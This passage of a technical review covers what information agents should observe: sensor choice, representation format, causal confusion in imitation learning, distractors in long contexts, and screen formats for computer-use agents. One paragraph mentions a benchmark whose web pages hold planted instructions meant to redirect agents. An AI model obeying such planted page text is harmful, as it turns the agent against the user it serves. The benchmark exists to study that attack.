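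One of their examples is a 3 × 3 grid in which the agent has to reach the bottom right corner from one of the other eight squares, chosen at random. A sensor on a square lets the agent detect when it is on that square. With sensors on all eight starting squares, the agent needs 2.25 steps on average. The average is the same with sensors on only the two squares directly above the goal, because the agent can go right when it detects no sensor and down when it detects one.

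For an agent that always takes the same action after the same observation, the minimum number of different observations equals the smallest number of different actions that a best policy can use. In the grid, a best policy needs only "right" and "down", so two observations are enough. But such a minimal set preserves only the best action for each state, which may be too little information to find the policy, as the example with the two huts showed.

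The general problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Even when the observations are already fixed, no algorithm can always determine whether some policy that uses its whole history will meet a given target. Konsta and colleagues prove that choosing the observations is at least as hard. The problem becomes decidable if the agent uses only its current observation:

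- If each observation always leads to the same action, the problem is NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.
- If the agent may choose actions at random, an algorithm can solve the problem with a reasonable amount of memory, but it may take a very long time.

These restrictions can make an agent appear to need better sensors than it does. Suppose an agent starts on one of four squares on a line, two on each side of the goal, and every move succeeds. If it observes which side it is on, it reaches the goal in 1.5 steps on average. If it observes only its distance from the goal, any rule that always moves the same way at a given distance fails from some squares, and choosing left or right at random takes 5 steps. An agent with memory can move right and turn around if the distance didn't shrink, which takes 2.25 steps. Each sensor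 has two possible readings, so the number of readings doesn't determine how useful a sensor is.

*Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) presents much faster methods for the decidable cases. Improving the original approach cut the time for one problem, a line of 249 squares, from 19 seconds to 0.3, though some cases still exceeded the three-minute limit. A new method handled problems about a thousand times larger than the original approach could. These faster methods still need a complete model with every transition probability, which few teams have for a hospital ward or an office inbox.

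### When sufficient information is still hard to use

An agent may receive everything it needs in a form that makes learning very difficult. In *Beyond Information Sufficiency*, Bhat, Suleymanova and Bellinger (2026) trained a six-jointed robot arm to reach for a target by commanding the velocity of its hand. One version of the observation described the arm by its joints, and the other by Cartesian coordinates (positions in space). Both versions had nine numbers and, in theory, equivalent information, but the agents' success rates differed by over 60 percentage points. The agent with Cartesian observations also worked on the physical robot without further training, while the one with joint observations failed.

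A simpler arm shows where the difficulty comes from. If an arm moves in a plane and has two links of lengths L₁ and L₂ with joint angles θ₁ and θ₂, its hand is at

x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

An agent controlling an arm can find the right direction to move the hand by subtracting the hand's position from the target's, if it observes both. If it observes the joint angles instead of the hand's position, it first has to learn the formulas that convert angles to position, which are much longer for an arm with six joints. The angles contain the information, but it is hard to extract, like the weekday from a date of birth.

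*Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar result. Joint positions and the target's position were theoretically sufficient, but the agents needed 150 to 200 million training steps to reach 80% of targets. Adding the hand's position raised this to 96% and cut the final distance to the target from 2–4 cm to 0.5 cm. A deeper network didn't solve the problem, so network size probably wasn't the cause. Adding velocities or the previous action made no further difference. But when the agent commanded absolute instead of relative positions, the best observation included the previous action. A designer who changes the action format should therefore reconsider the observations too.

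The format of the actions can cause the same difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Skills Using Compliant Movement Primitives* (2020) points out that pushing with a constant force is a simple policy if the agent commands the force at the hand. If it commands joint torques, the same push requires different torques in every pose. Some designers therefore express observations and actions in the same terms. *Kinematics-Aware Diffusion Policy with Consistent 3D Observation and Action Space* (2025) describes several ways to do this, including drawing the robot's gripper into the camera image so the picture represents both.

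Some changes of format make little difference. Hamilton and colleagues also retrained their spacecraft with some or all positions measured from the spacecraft instead of from the target. Success rates stayed between 63% and 74%, probably because the conversion is mostly simple arithmetic that a network learns quickly. They expect a larger effect for a spacecraft that also rotates. Kim and Ha likewise saw no notable difference between joint-based and Cartesian coordinates on their tasks. Bhat and colleagues found their gap with one arm on one reaching task, so their result shows that format can be decisive but not how often it is.

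### A procedure for a team

A team could combine these methods as follows.

1. **List the values that could change a decision.** Ask the people whom the agent will affect as well as the engineers, and include values that the current reward leaves out, such as whether another copy of a file exists.
2. **Build pairs of test situations.** The two situations in each pair should differ only in one of these values and call for different actions. If the agent's history comes out the same in both, training can't help. The team needs another source of information, or an agent that takes the cautious action whenever it can't tell.
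3. **Put the information in a convenient form.** An agent that moves a hand should receive the hand's position, and one that cancels reservations should receive the number of matching records.
4. **Log more than the agent uses.** If the team can acceptably record the other candidates during trials, it can test them later without collecting new data.
5. **Choose the measures before training.** Count rare, serious failures separately so that they don't disappear into an average.
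6. **Compare sets of observations.** With three or four optional sensors, train agents on every combination with several seeds. With more, use a search or a selection algorithm to find a promising set, then train agents with each sensor added or removed.
7. **Prune one channel at a time.** Before removing anything that guards against a rare disaster, test the agent in situations where that disaster could happen.
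8. **Probe the finished agent for each value on the list.** Then use the pairs from step 2 to check that it acts on them.
9. **Repeat the process when the reward or the task changes.** An encoder that trained on the old reward may have discarded something that the new one depends on.

The early steps take little work, and step 2 can prevent a lot of wasted training. Most of the work is in step 6. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, so a team should treat it as a starting point.

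### Probing the representation

For step 8, the team runs the agent in many test situations and saves its state representation together with the true value of the quantity in question, such as whether a backup is running. The team then fits a simple formula that predicts the value from the representation, and checks the formula on episodes it didn't use for fitting.

Overall accuracy can mislead here, as with the backup flag. The team should compare the probe with a formula that always gives the most common answer and count missed backups and false alarms separately.

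If the probe fails, the team should next fit a more powerful model to the agent's full history. If that model succeeds, the information reached the agent, but the representation either lost it or stores it in a form that the probe's simple formula can't extract. A computed feature, a better memory or different training might fix this. If the second model also fails, the agent probably never received the information, and the team should look for a new sensor or log.

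Even when a probe recovers a feature with high accuracy, that accuracy may not be enough for the task. Raman and colleagues found that features with 95% accuracy were too unreliable for near-optimal results in two of the tasks they tested, Pong and a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes.

The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the value. If every backup in the data ran at night, a representation that records only the time of day will pass. The team can check for this by including daytime backups and nights without backups in the test.

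Probes should also try to predict which action is best, or how the action values compare. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) proves that a representation can contain enough information to predict how good a situation is without containing enough to choose an action. The paper's summary explains that two states can look equally good but need opposite actions. For the agent on the line, a probe could use the distance to the goal to predict exactly how many steps the best policy would need, but not whether to go left or right.

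Finally, the agent may have the information but not use it. Luo and colleagues' language models often chose a worse move than a probe of their own activations did. To test whether the server agent uses its information about backups, the team can run it with and without a backup in progress, keeping everything else the same, and check that it waits when there is a backup and restarts when there isn't.

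## When does extra information make an agent decide worse?

Extra information can make a trained agent decide worse, although in theory it can't hurt an ideal decision-maker that acts alone and gets the information for free. When Hamilton and colleagues gave their simulated spacecraft an accurate count of the points it had inspected, its reward fell by more than half.

The argument for the ideal case is short. Suppose the agent can observe some variable X before choosing an action a, and U is how well things turn out. Then

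E[ maxₐ E(U | a, X) ] ≥ maxₐ E(U | a)

The right side is the result of the best action without knowing X. The agent can still take that action whatever X turns out to be, so picking the best action for each value of X can't do worse on average. This is why an unreliable backup flag was worth 0 to the server agent rather than a negative amount.

Extra information can leave an agent worse off when it isn't acting alone, because other people may react to what it knows. For example, an insurer might turn away a customer who has seen the result of a medical test but accept one who hasn't.

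The argument also depends on the agent knowing the correct probabilities, while a trained agent has to estimate them from limited data. The more inputs it has, the more wrong rules will fit that data. Suppose a robot learns from ten recorded choices between left and right, and its observation includes 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no inputs that vary at random. The chance that a particular input matches all ten choices is 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is 62%. With 20 recorded choices, the chance that at least one input matches them all falls to about 0.1%.

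More data removes coincidences like these, but it doesn't help when an irrelevant input accompanies the right action for a systematic reason, which often happens when agents learn by imitation.

### The brake light on the dashboard

In behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a network learns to predict an expert's recorded action from the observation at that moment. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how this can go wrong by comparing two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, while network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked.

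Network A's input includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so A can predict braking very accurately from the light alone. But when A is driving, the light comes on only after A has braked, so A may never brake for a pedestrian. Network B's input doesn't include the light, and B learns to respond to the pedestrian. A's fault is causal confusion, which Tien and colleagues also found in learned rewards. It isn't aliasing, because A has all the information B has.

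To test this, de Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged hopping robot, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were agents that had already mastered the tasks. For each task, the researchers trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action in the observation. In the car and robot tasks, the action appeared as an extra number, which was replaced with random noise in the version without it. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a digit in the corner of the picture, and the version without it used the original picture.

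All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they hadn't trained on. The networks that didn't receive the previous action approached the expert's performance on the task as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that did receive it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the network that received the previous action predicted the expert's moves better but played worse, so a developer who chose by prediction accuracy would have picked the wrong network.

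Wang and colleagues ran a driving experiment in a realistic video game. Adding the car's own recent path to the input improved predictions of the expert's actions, but the car drove only 54% as far as it did without the path. On average, it needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3 and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, although the collision counts varied a lot.

### Repeating the last action and staying stopped

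A driver's previous action can predict the next one very accurately. Suppose a driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, and the camera records ten frames per second. The driver's action changes in only 2 of every 600 frames, so the rule "repeat the last frame's action" correctly predicts 99.7% of the driver's actions. But a car that follows this rule and starts with the brake off will never brake.

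Researchers call this the copycat problem. In the related inertia problem, a car that observes its own speed learns to stay stopped once it has stopped. A recording of a wait at a red light contains hundreds of frames in which the stopped car stays stopped and only one in which it pulls away.

An agent can pick up these habits even if it isn't given its previous action, because it can often infer that action from its last few observations. Deleting the whole history would prevent this, but would also remove important information. Uber's software in Tempe, for example, needed the pedestrian's earlier positions to work out where she was going. Wang and colleagues left out only the car's own past path, which is much safer to remove.

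Statistics on the recordings may not identify the misleading input. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues found that the previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the two variables the expert used carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. Once the previous state and action were known, all three variables added almost no information, so a standard test would have ruled out all three as influences on the expert. The test fails because the previous state and action already determine the car's current position and speed.

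### Finding the real causes by experiment

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to experiment with the inputs:

1. Train one network on the demonstrations while hiding a different random subset of the inputs each time, and tell the network which ones are hidden. The result contains a policy for every possible subset.
2. Run the policies for different subsets and record the total reward of each run. Alternatively, collect situations in which the policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do there.
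3. Use the results to score each input by how much it helps, and try subsets with high-scoring inputs more often.
4. Keep the subset with the best score.

In MountainCar and the hopping task, trial runs closed most of the performance gap within tens of episodes, and the method identified the correct inputs. Another imitation method, which trains an agent to produce whole runs that resemble the expert's, also did well on the hopping task but needed about 1,500 episodes. DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the situations the learner reaches, needed hundreds of labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in the hopping task.

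For the Atari games, the researchers first compressed each picture into 30 or 50 numbers. Trial runs removed the harm caused by the extra digit in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. Asking the expert didn't work in these games, probably because an agent that agrees more with the expert doesn't always score higher.

The method works best when each input is either entirely relevant or entirely irrelevant. Blending MountainCar's three inputs lowered the average reward from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert questions. Trial runs also require letting faulty policies act, which is fine in a video game but dangerous on a public road, where a policy under test might brake only when the car's brake light is already on.

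### Confusion or unfamiliar situations?

Some researchers attribute such failures to covariate shift rather than causal confusion, according to earlier work described in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026). In their view, an agent's small mistakes take it into situations that are rare in the demonstrations, where it makes bigger mistakes. If the agent relies on the wrong input, the designer might remove that input, but if it fails because the situations are unfamiliar, it needs expert advice about them.

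The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. While the expert is driving, a network that relies on the brake light predicts well because the light comes on when the expert brakes. This reliance does harm only once the network is in control and the situations change. A designer can check for it by switching only the light in a single scene. If the network's action changes, it is using the light. If the action stays the same and the agent still fails in unfamiliar places, more varied demonstrations are more likely to help.

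Guo and colleagues studied a case in which extra data doesn't help, at least in theory. They trained a small module to correct the movements of a large robot model, which they left unchanged. Whenever the robot was about to fail, a human operator took over, and the module learned from the difference between the operator's action and the one the large model had output.

Suppose the large model's action would move the gripper 10 mm, but the operator moves it 12 mm. The module should learn to add 2 mm. But if its input includes the large model's action, it can fit the data by canceling the 10 mm and learning the operator's whole movement from the camera images. That is much harder. The large model has just failed at it, and the module has only a few takeovers to learn from. Guo and colleagues prove that if the module can represent any function of its inputs, learning the correction this way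 is equivalent to imitating the operator from scratch.

In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model succeeded 57.5% of the time on its own and 95% with the module. When the module also received the intended action, success fell to 40%. In many failures, the gripper hovered above the target and made small back-and-forth adjustments until time ran out. Each figure is an average over only ten trials, but the gap is large.

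Despite the proof, withholding the action makes the shortcut harder to learn but not impossible. The large model computes its action mostly from camera images and joint positions that the module also receives, so a powerful enough module could reconstruct the action and cancel it. Withholding the action could also remove useful information. If the large model sometimes acts well and sometimes badly in the same scene, the right correction depends on which action it has chosen, and the module receives only the size of the intended movement, not its direction.

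Guo and colleagues did the opposite with GPT-6 Astra, adding its previous output to its next prompt because they couldn't retrain it. They also added the robot's position at the start and end of the operator's takeover. The success rate for putting a mug in a microwave rose from 94.8% to 99.6%. They didn't test a prompt without the previous output, so it isn't clear how much it helped, but it evidently didn't cause the same failure.

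Clutter can mislead a robot that learns from demonstrations. If a bowl always stands beside the cup, the robot may learn to reach for the spot next to the bowl instead of for the cup. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) lets the teacher identify the relevant objects with physical markers and spoken descriptions. It trains one network with the rest of the image hidden, then trains a second to extract the same features from the full image, so the finished robot doesn't need the markers.

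In simulation, robots learned to pick up a red block from demonstrations in which it was on the left or right side of a table. After 120 demonstrations, a robot trained with CIVIL could almost always pick up the block from the middle of the table, where it had never seen the block before. Robots trained with the five comparison methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. The gap was smaller in familiar positions, where CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the others more than 50%. CIVIL also received the block's exact position during training, so hiding the clutter probably only partly explains its success.

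### An angle that made logs harder to grasp

Extra information can also hinder an agent that learns by trial and error rather than by imitating an expert. *Multi-log grasping using reinforcement learning and virtual visual servoing* (Wallin, Wiberg and Servin, 2024) describes an agent trained to pick up logs with a simulated forestry crane. The agent received images from a virtual camera on the crane's grapple and 16 numbers, including the position of a target log relative to the grapple. The researchers deliberately left out the angle between the grapple and that log.

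They then changed the observations and measured how many lessons of increasing difficulty the agent passed in 20 million training steps, counting repeats of the final lesson.

| Observations | Lessons passed (average of five runs) |
|---|---|
| Original set | 91.2 |
| Target angle added | 18.6 |
| Crane's joint angles added | 10.4 |
| Grayscale image removed | 47.0 |
| Depth image removed | 10.4 |
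| Both images removed, target angle added | 1.8 |

The result is surprising because part of the reward depended on lining up the grapple with the target angle. Wallin and colleagues argue that an agent without the angle has to find it in the images and so learns to use them well, while an agent that receives the angle has less reason to do so. The images also show how the other logs are lying, which matters when the agent tries to pick up several at once.

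However, they had tuned the training settings and the lessons for the original set of observations, which put the other versions at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would tune the training settings separately for each set. They also point out that an agent in an earlier study learned to grasp a single log from the log's known position and angle. The angle can therefore help in a different setup, just as a computed feature helped Tien and colleagues' scratching robot.

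### How a few misleading passages distract a language model

A language model has a further problem, because everything in its context competes for attention. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each passage gets a score, z, for how relevant it appears. Slightly simplified, the passage's share of the attention is

e^z / (the sum of e^z over all passages)

Suppose the passage with the answer has an attention score of 9 and each of 100 irrelevant passages has a score of 1. After softmax, the passage with the answer gets 97% of the attention. Replacing ten of the irrelevant passages with misleading ones that score 8 reduces that share to 21%. Replacing the other 90 as well reduces it to 3%, so the first ten replacements cause most of the loss.

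These scores come from an illustration in *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026), which tests whether accuracy follows the same pattern. The researchers gave models contexts of up to 128,000 tokens that included a passage with the answer to a question. The rest was a mix of irrelevant text and "hard distractors", Wikipedia passages on the question's topic that didn't contain the answer. They varied the share of hard distractors while keeping the length fixed.

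In one example, the first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of the model Qwen2.5-7B's loss in accuracy. If every distractor did equal harm, the figure would be 10%. The share varied a lot between models and datasets, and in some settings the first 10% did no harm. Measurements inside another model, Llama-3.1-8B, fit the explanation. In the parts of the network that locate answers, a hard distractor attracted on average about as much attention as 340 irrelevant passages of the same length.

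A distractor can do harm even if it doesn't resemble the answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put different sentences before "The capital of Germany is". "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently" lowered the score for "Berlin" by 2.3, nearly as much as the false statement that the capital is Munich, which lowered it by 2.6. If the scores of other words stayed the same, a drop of 2.3 would make the odds of "Berlin" about ten times worse. The word "Calculator" alone lowered the score by only 0.2. Their analysis of the models' inner workings used five older open models with at most about 8 billion parameters, so it may not carry over to larger ones.

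### Length, similarity and position

Longer contexts often contain more distractors, so it is hard to tell whether the length or the distractors reduce accuracy. Gao and colleagues separated the two by shortening the context in different ways. One version started with 80% hard distractors and removed only those, while another started with 20% and removed only random passages. Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both as the context shrank from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard distractors had a clear advantage only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3% of the distractors in the first version and 97% in the second. A filter that removes most of the hard distractors may therefore improve accuracy mainly by shortening the context.

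*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, by Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment that instead kept the context length at about 20,000 tokens and varied the type of distractor. Models had to find one record among 300, such as the name of Stannis Baratheon's castle.

| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
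| Unrelated objects | 100% | 100% |
| Other kinds of fact from the same fictional world | 100% | 100% |
| Same sentence pattern, different characters | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Same sentence pattern, characters with the same surname | 100% | 98.3% |

Similar records can apparently reduce accuracy even when length is held fixed, but the evidence is thin. The 88.9% reflects four errors in 36 answers and is the only statistically significant drop in the table. About a third of the requests to Claude also failed for technical reasons. GPT-4.1 always cited the correct record, so its few errors came from how it used the record rather than from failing to find it.

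In another of their tests, they hid a secret code among 50 other sentences, and the small model Gemma-3-4B found it every time. When one of those sentences gave a different code in exactly the same words, accuracy fell to 67%, and with two such sentences it fell to 33%. Guessing would have produced 50% and 33%, because nothing in the text indicated which code was right. This is aliasing, and even a model with perfect attention couldn't reliably pick the right code.

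The position of the evidence matters too. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. All three did worst when the sentence they needed was near the middle of the context, where Jev's accuracy fell to 80.4%. All three also became less accurate as contexts grew. On one benchmark, Jev's accuracy was 93.5% for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% for inputs of around 20,000, but the longer inputs had different questions, which may have been harder.

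The problem therefore persists in 2026. Duan and colleagues ran two GPT-6 models on their main benchmark but not on the tests of position and length, so their results don't show whether those models have the same weakness.

### When models ignore the noise

Models cope well with some kinds of noise. In Ghaffari and colleagues' tests, Gemma-3-4B still found a secret code every time after the number of unrelated sentences rose from 100 to 400. But even with 400 sentences, the context was only about 5,400 tokens long.

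Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, ran a much longer test. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek models 12 facts and rules to remember, then continued the conversation for up to 200 turns. Every user message contained 400 to 800 words of distracting text, some of which contradicted the facts. The models retained the key facts and instructions far better than Ma and Liu had expected.

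The design may have made this easier. At each turn, the model had to summarize the session or answer a question that depended on the 12 facts. Its replies kept repeating the facts, so it rarely had to look back to the start of the conversation. Simple recall is also easier than reasoning. Ma and Liu cite a study by Du and colleagues in which longer inputs reduced accuracy by 14% to 85%, even though the models could retrieve all the evidence they needed.

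### What each remedy can throw away

| Remedy | What it does | When it discards something needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the input | Makes the shortcut unavailable | The input also carries information that the decision depends on |
| Hide inputs at random during training | Discourages reliance on any one input | No other input can stand in for the hidden one |
| Vary the data | Breaks the link between a misleading feature and the right action | The feature that varies should change the action |
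| Intervene with trial runs or expert questions | Measures which inputs help | An input matters only in situations that the trials don't include |
| Filter the context | Removes distractors and shortens the input | The filter misses a passage that the model needs |

Removing the brake light does no harm, because a driver doesn't need it to decide when to brake. Removing the speedometer is riskier, because although an agent that sees the car's speed can wrongly learn to stay stopped, it also needs the speed to judge how early to brake. Dai and colleagues' masking carries a similar risk. In one of their tasks, the robot should open a drawer if a lamp is on and move a sliding door if the lamp is off. If the teacher forgot to mention the lamp, the mask would hide it and the robot could not learn which to do.

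Random hiding keeps every input available to the finished agent, including the misleading ones. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, it helped in MountainCar, the hopping task and UpNDown, but not in Pong or Enduro. Trial runs worked better than random hiding in MountainCar, the hopping task, Pong and Enduro.

Varying the data works if the variation is independent of the right action. A designer could edit the driving recordings so that the brake light is on in a random half of the frames, which would make the light useless as a predictor. But randomly recoloring the robot's images while keeping the recorded actions could teach the robot to ignore whether the lamp is on. A comparison method that trained on recolored images detected the lamp less precisely than CIVIL, but so did a method that used general-purpose image features, so recoloring may not have been the reason.

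Trial runs are good for finding inputs that regularly mislead an agent, but they can miss the value of an input that is rarely needed. A few dozen drives on dry roads would suggest that a car doesn't need its ice warning.

Changing a model's internal processing involves similar trade-offs. When Kukreja and colleagues undid the effect of irrelevant text across the middle layers of their models, they recovered 41% to 90% of the lost support for the right answer but removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of helpful text. A more selective change stopped about ten attention heads (small components that move information between words) from reading the added text. This recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average and kept most of the benefit of helpful text.

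Filtering the context can lower accuracy if the filter sometimes removes evidence the model needs. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly with the full context and 98% with a short context that contains all the necessary evidence, but always fails when the filter removes any of that evidence. The filter then improves accuracy only if it keeps all the necessary evidence more than 90/98, or about 92%, of the time. If it keeps each necessary passage 95% of the time, accuracy rises to 93% on questions that depend on one passage. On questions that depend on three passages, it keeps all three only 86% of the time if its mistakes are independent, and accuracy falls to 84%.

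## What should a language-model agent see of a screen, a web page or its own past?

An agent that uses a computer faces the filtering problem at every step. The software around the model, often called a harness, must choose a format for the current screen and decide how much of the earlier work to keep in the context. A bad choice can remove a detail that a decision depends on, but keeping everything is slow and expensive.

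### One page in three formats

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the overdue invoice on a web page. A screenshot shows "Invoice 1041, $80" in black and "Invoice 1042, $95" in red. Each line ends with two icons, a paper plane for sending and a trash can for deleting.

An accessibility tree is a structured text description of a screen's elements, which developers originally made for screen readers. For this page, it might be:

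```
list
  item "Invoice 1041, $80"
    button [1]
    button [2]
  item "Invoice 1042, $95"
    button [3]
    button [4]
button [5] "Archive all"
```

The full code of the page is longer. This is the part for the second invoice:

```
<li class="r7 x3">Invoice 1042, $95
  <button id="b1"><svg><path d="M2 9L22 2L15 22"/></svg></button>
  <button id="b2"><svg><path d="M5 6h14v15H5z"/></svg></button>
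</li>
```

The code "x3" refers to a separate style file that turns the text red, and the strings after "d=" trace the outlines of the icons.

| Value | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | Full code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which invoice is red | Visible | Missing | Needs the style file |
| What the icon buttons do | Visible | Missing | Present but hard to extract |
| Whether "Archive all" exists | Only after scrolling down | Present | Present |
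| Exactly what to click | The agent estimates a position | Numbered | Numbered |

The agent can't do this task reliably from the tree alone, because the page's developer didn't label the icon buttons and the tree leaves out colors. The tree would be identical if the other invoice were overdue or the icons were in a different order. Because of this aliasing, an agent that guesses has a one in four chance of pressing the right button.

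The gaps in the screenshot are easier to fill. The agent can scroll down to find "Archive all", but it may have to press an unlabeled button to learn what the button does, which could delete the wrong invoice.

Screenshots make it harder to click accurately. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) describes GTA1, an agent that works from screenshots alone. In one task, its planning model correctly decided to click a blue "Open" button, but a second model kept supplying the wrong coordinates, and the agent failed after 100 steps. This kind of repetition appeared in 23% of GTA1's failures.

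An agent can also receive a screenshot and a tree together. Another option, Set-of-Marks, draws a numbered label on each clickable element in the screenshot, so the agent can answer with a number instead of a position.

### Do agents do better with a screenshot?

In *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on phones. They wrote 75 everyday tasks, such as setting a timer or planning a route, for 25 Android apps. GPT-4o and o4-mini each attempted every task twice, once with a simplified text version of the screen's element tree and once with the same text plus a screenshot, for 300 runs.

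| Model and input | Tasks completed | Average steps | Model cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text | 20 of 75 (26.7%) | 6.3 | $0.09 |
| GPT-4o, text and screenshot | 24 of 75 (32.0%) | 5.7 | $2.46 |
| o4-mini, text | 22 of 75 (29.3%) | 7.4 | $0.008 |
| o4-mini, text and screenshot | 25 of 75 (33.3%) | 7.0 | $0.19 |

Gains of three or four tasks could easily be due to chance. Screenshots also could do little to help, because the harness failed to retrieve the app's elements in almost a third of the runs. When elements were missing from an app such as Reddit, a screenshot gave the agent more information, but the agent still couldn't press the buttons.

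Screenshots seemed to reduce bad choices. Runs that failed because the model understood the screen but picked the wrong action fell from 10 to 7 with GPT-4o and from 7 to 3 with o4-mini. However, o4-mini reached the ten-step limit in 7 runs with screenshots, up from 3.

The 25-fold increase in cost looks too high to generalize. At the study's price of $2.50 per million input tokens, $2.46 buys nearly a million tokens, or about 170,000 per step. A screenshot normally takes a few thousand tokens at most, so the increase probably comes from how this agent sent its images.

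Text isn't necessarily faster than pictures either. Abhyankar and colleagues measured the delays of Agent S2, a desktop agent, running on GPT-4.1. Building an accessibility tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, depending on the application, and the tree added thousands of tokens to each prompt. They also counted the agent's steps on one task in each of nine applications, with a limit of 50 steps per task. The table starts with the tasks where adding the tree saved the most steps.

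| Application | Screenshot | Screenshot and tree | Screenshot, tree and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP (image editing) | 49 | 17 | 12 |
| Operating system | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Chrome | 11 | 8 | 17 |
| VLC (video) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| VS Code (programming) | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| LibreOffice Impress | 32 | 50 | 50 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| LibreOffice Calc | 14 | 50 | 10 |

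Adding the tree increased the number of steps in five applications and reduced it in three. All three LibreOffice tasks reached the limit. Trees for those programs can contain thousands of elements, and the researchers cut trees off at 10,000 tokens, so the agent may have received a long list that still lacked the button it needed. But each application had only one task, so many of these differences could come from the task or from chance.

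A comparison on the web found no clear difference between giving an agent the tree alone and adding a screenshot. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on a copy of Google Calendar. It completed 13 of 104 tasks with the tree alone and 9 of 105 with the tree and a screenshot. These figures are compatible with anything from screenshots lowering success by about 12 percentage points to raising it by about 4. The success rates may have been low because the study was about attacks and the pages contained planted instructions. The researchers had ruled out full page code in advance because it uses far more tokens.

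The newest of these models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, came out in June 2025, so the results are a poor guide to which format a current model would use best. They are still a reason to test formats on the application being built.

### What newer benchmarks use

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 300 tasks across Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. The models were given only screenshots, because every platform can provide them, while accessibility trees may be incomplete or unavailable. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average success rate of 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. It completed 81.3% of tasks on Android, more than people did, but only 41.7% on iOS, where people completed 75.2%.

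Strong agents can evidently do a lot with screenshots alone. But the experiments include no other format, so they don't show whether a tree would have helped on iOS. The benchmark software supports trees and combined input, so that comparison would be fairly easy to run. It also supports Set-of-Marks, although Shen and colleagues warn that the marks can clutter the picture or draw the agent toward irrelevant elements.

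The agents received the current screenshot and their last three steps, each with its screenshot. People needed an average of 67.5 steps per task, so most of the steps would have dropped out of an agent's context by the end. One agent submitted the same bank transfer twice, and a second agent duplicated one booking and omitted another. A short history could easily cause such mistakes, but the researchers didn't test whether a longer one would prevent them.

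Agents also stopped without saving a document that looked finished. A screenshot may not make unsaved edits obvious, so the harness in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) keeps its own count of them in each window. It also counts identical failed calls and the actions left. These counts are computed features, like the number of matching reservations in Zhao and colleagues' search tool.

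### Filtering a page by what the agent plans to do

A long page can contain hundreds of lines that have nothing to do with the task. One way to shorten it is to keep only the passages worded most like the task, but this can drop a button the agent needs, such as "Next" when the task is "book a flight".

Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2025), in *LineRetriever*, instead had a language model choose lines according to what the agent was likely to do next:

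1. The harness numbers each line of the accessibility tree.
2. A small model receives the numbered tree, the goal and, optionally, the agent's previous actions. It returns the ranges of lines that are likely to matter for coming steps.
3. The harness deletes the other lines. In a gentler version, it keeps an outline of the page, made up of the numbers and roles of the elements that contain the selected lines.
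4. A larger model receives the shortened page and chooses the action.

The tests used GPT-4.1 as the agent and GPT-4.1-mini as the filter. WebArena and WorkArena are collections of multi-step web tasks.

| What the agent received | WebArena success | Tree removed | WorkArena success | Tree removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, cut at the bottom if too long | 32.3% | 3% | 52.7% | 0% |
| Selected lines | 24.9% | 73% | 44.8% | 61% |
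| Selected lines and outline | 30.2% | 24% | 49.1% | 30% |
| Passages similar to the goal and past actions | 7.8% | 72% | 19.4% | 52% |

Choosing lines by plan worked much better than choosing passages by similarity, but neither version of the filter beat the nearly complete tree. Kerboua and colleagues suggest that heavy pruning produces trees unlike those the model learned to read. The version with an outline also removed far less text, which may instead explain its better results. On a third benchmark, where each task is a single step, removing 72% of the tree left the success rate unchanged at only about 14%.

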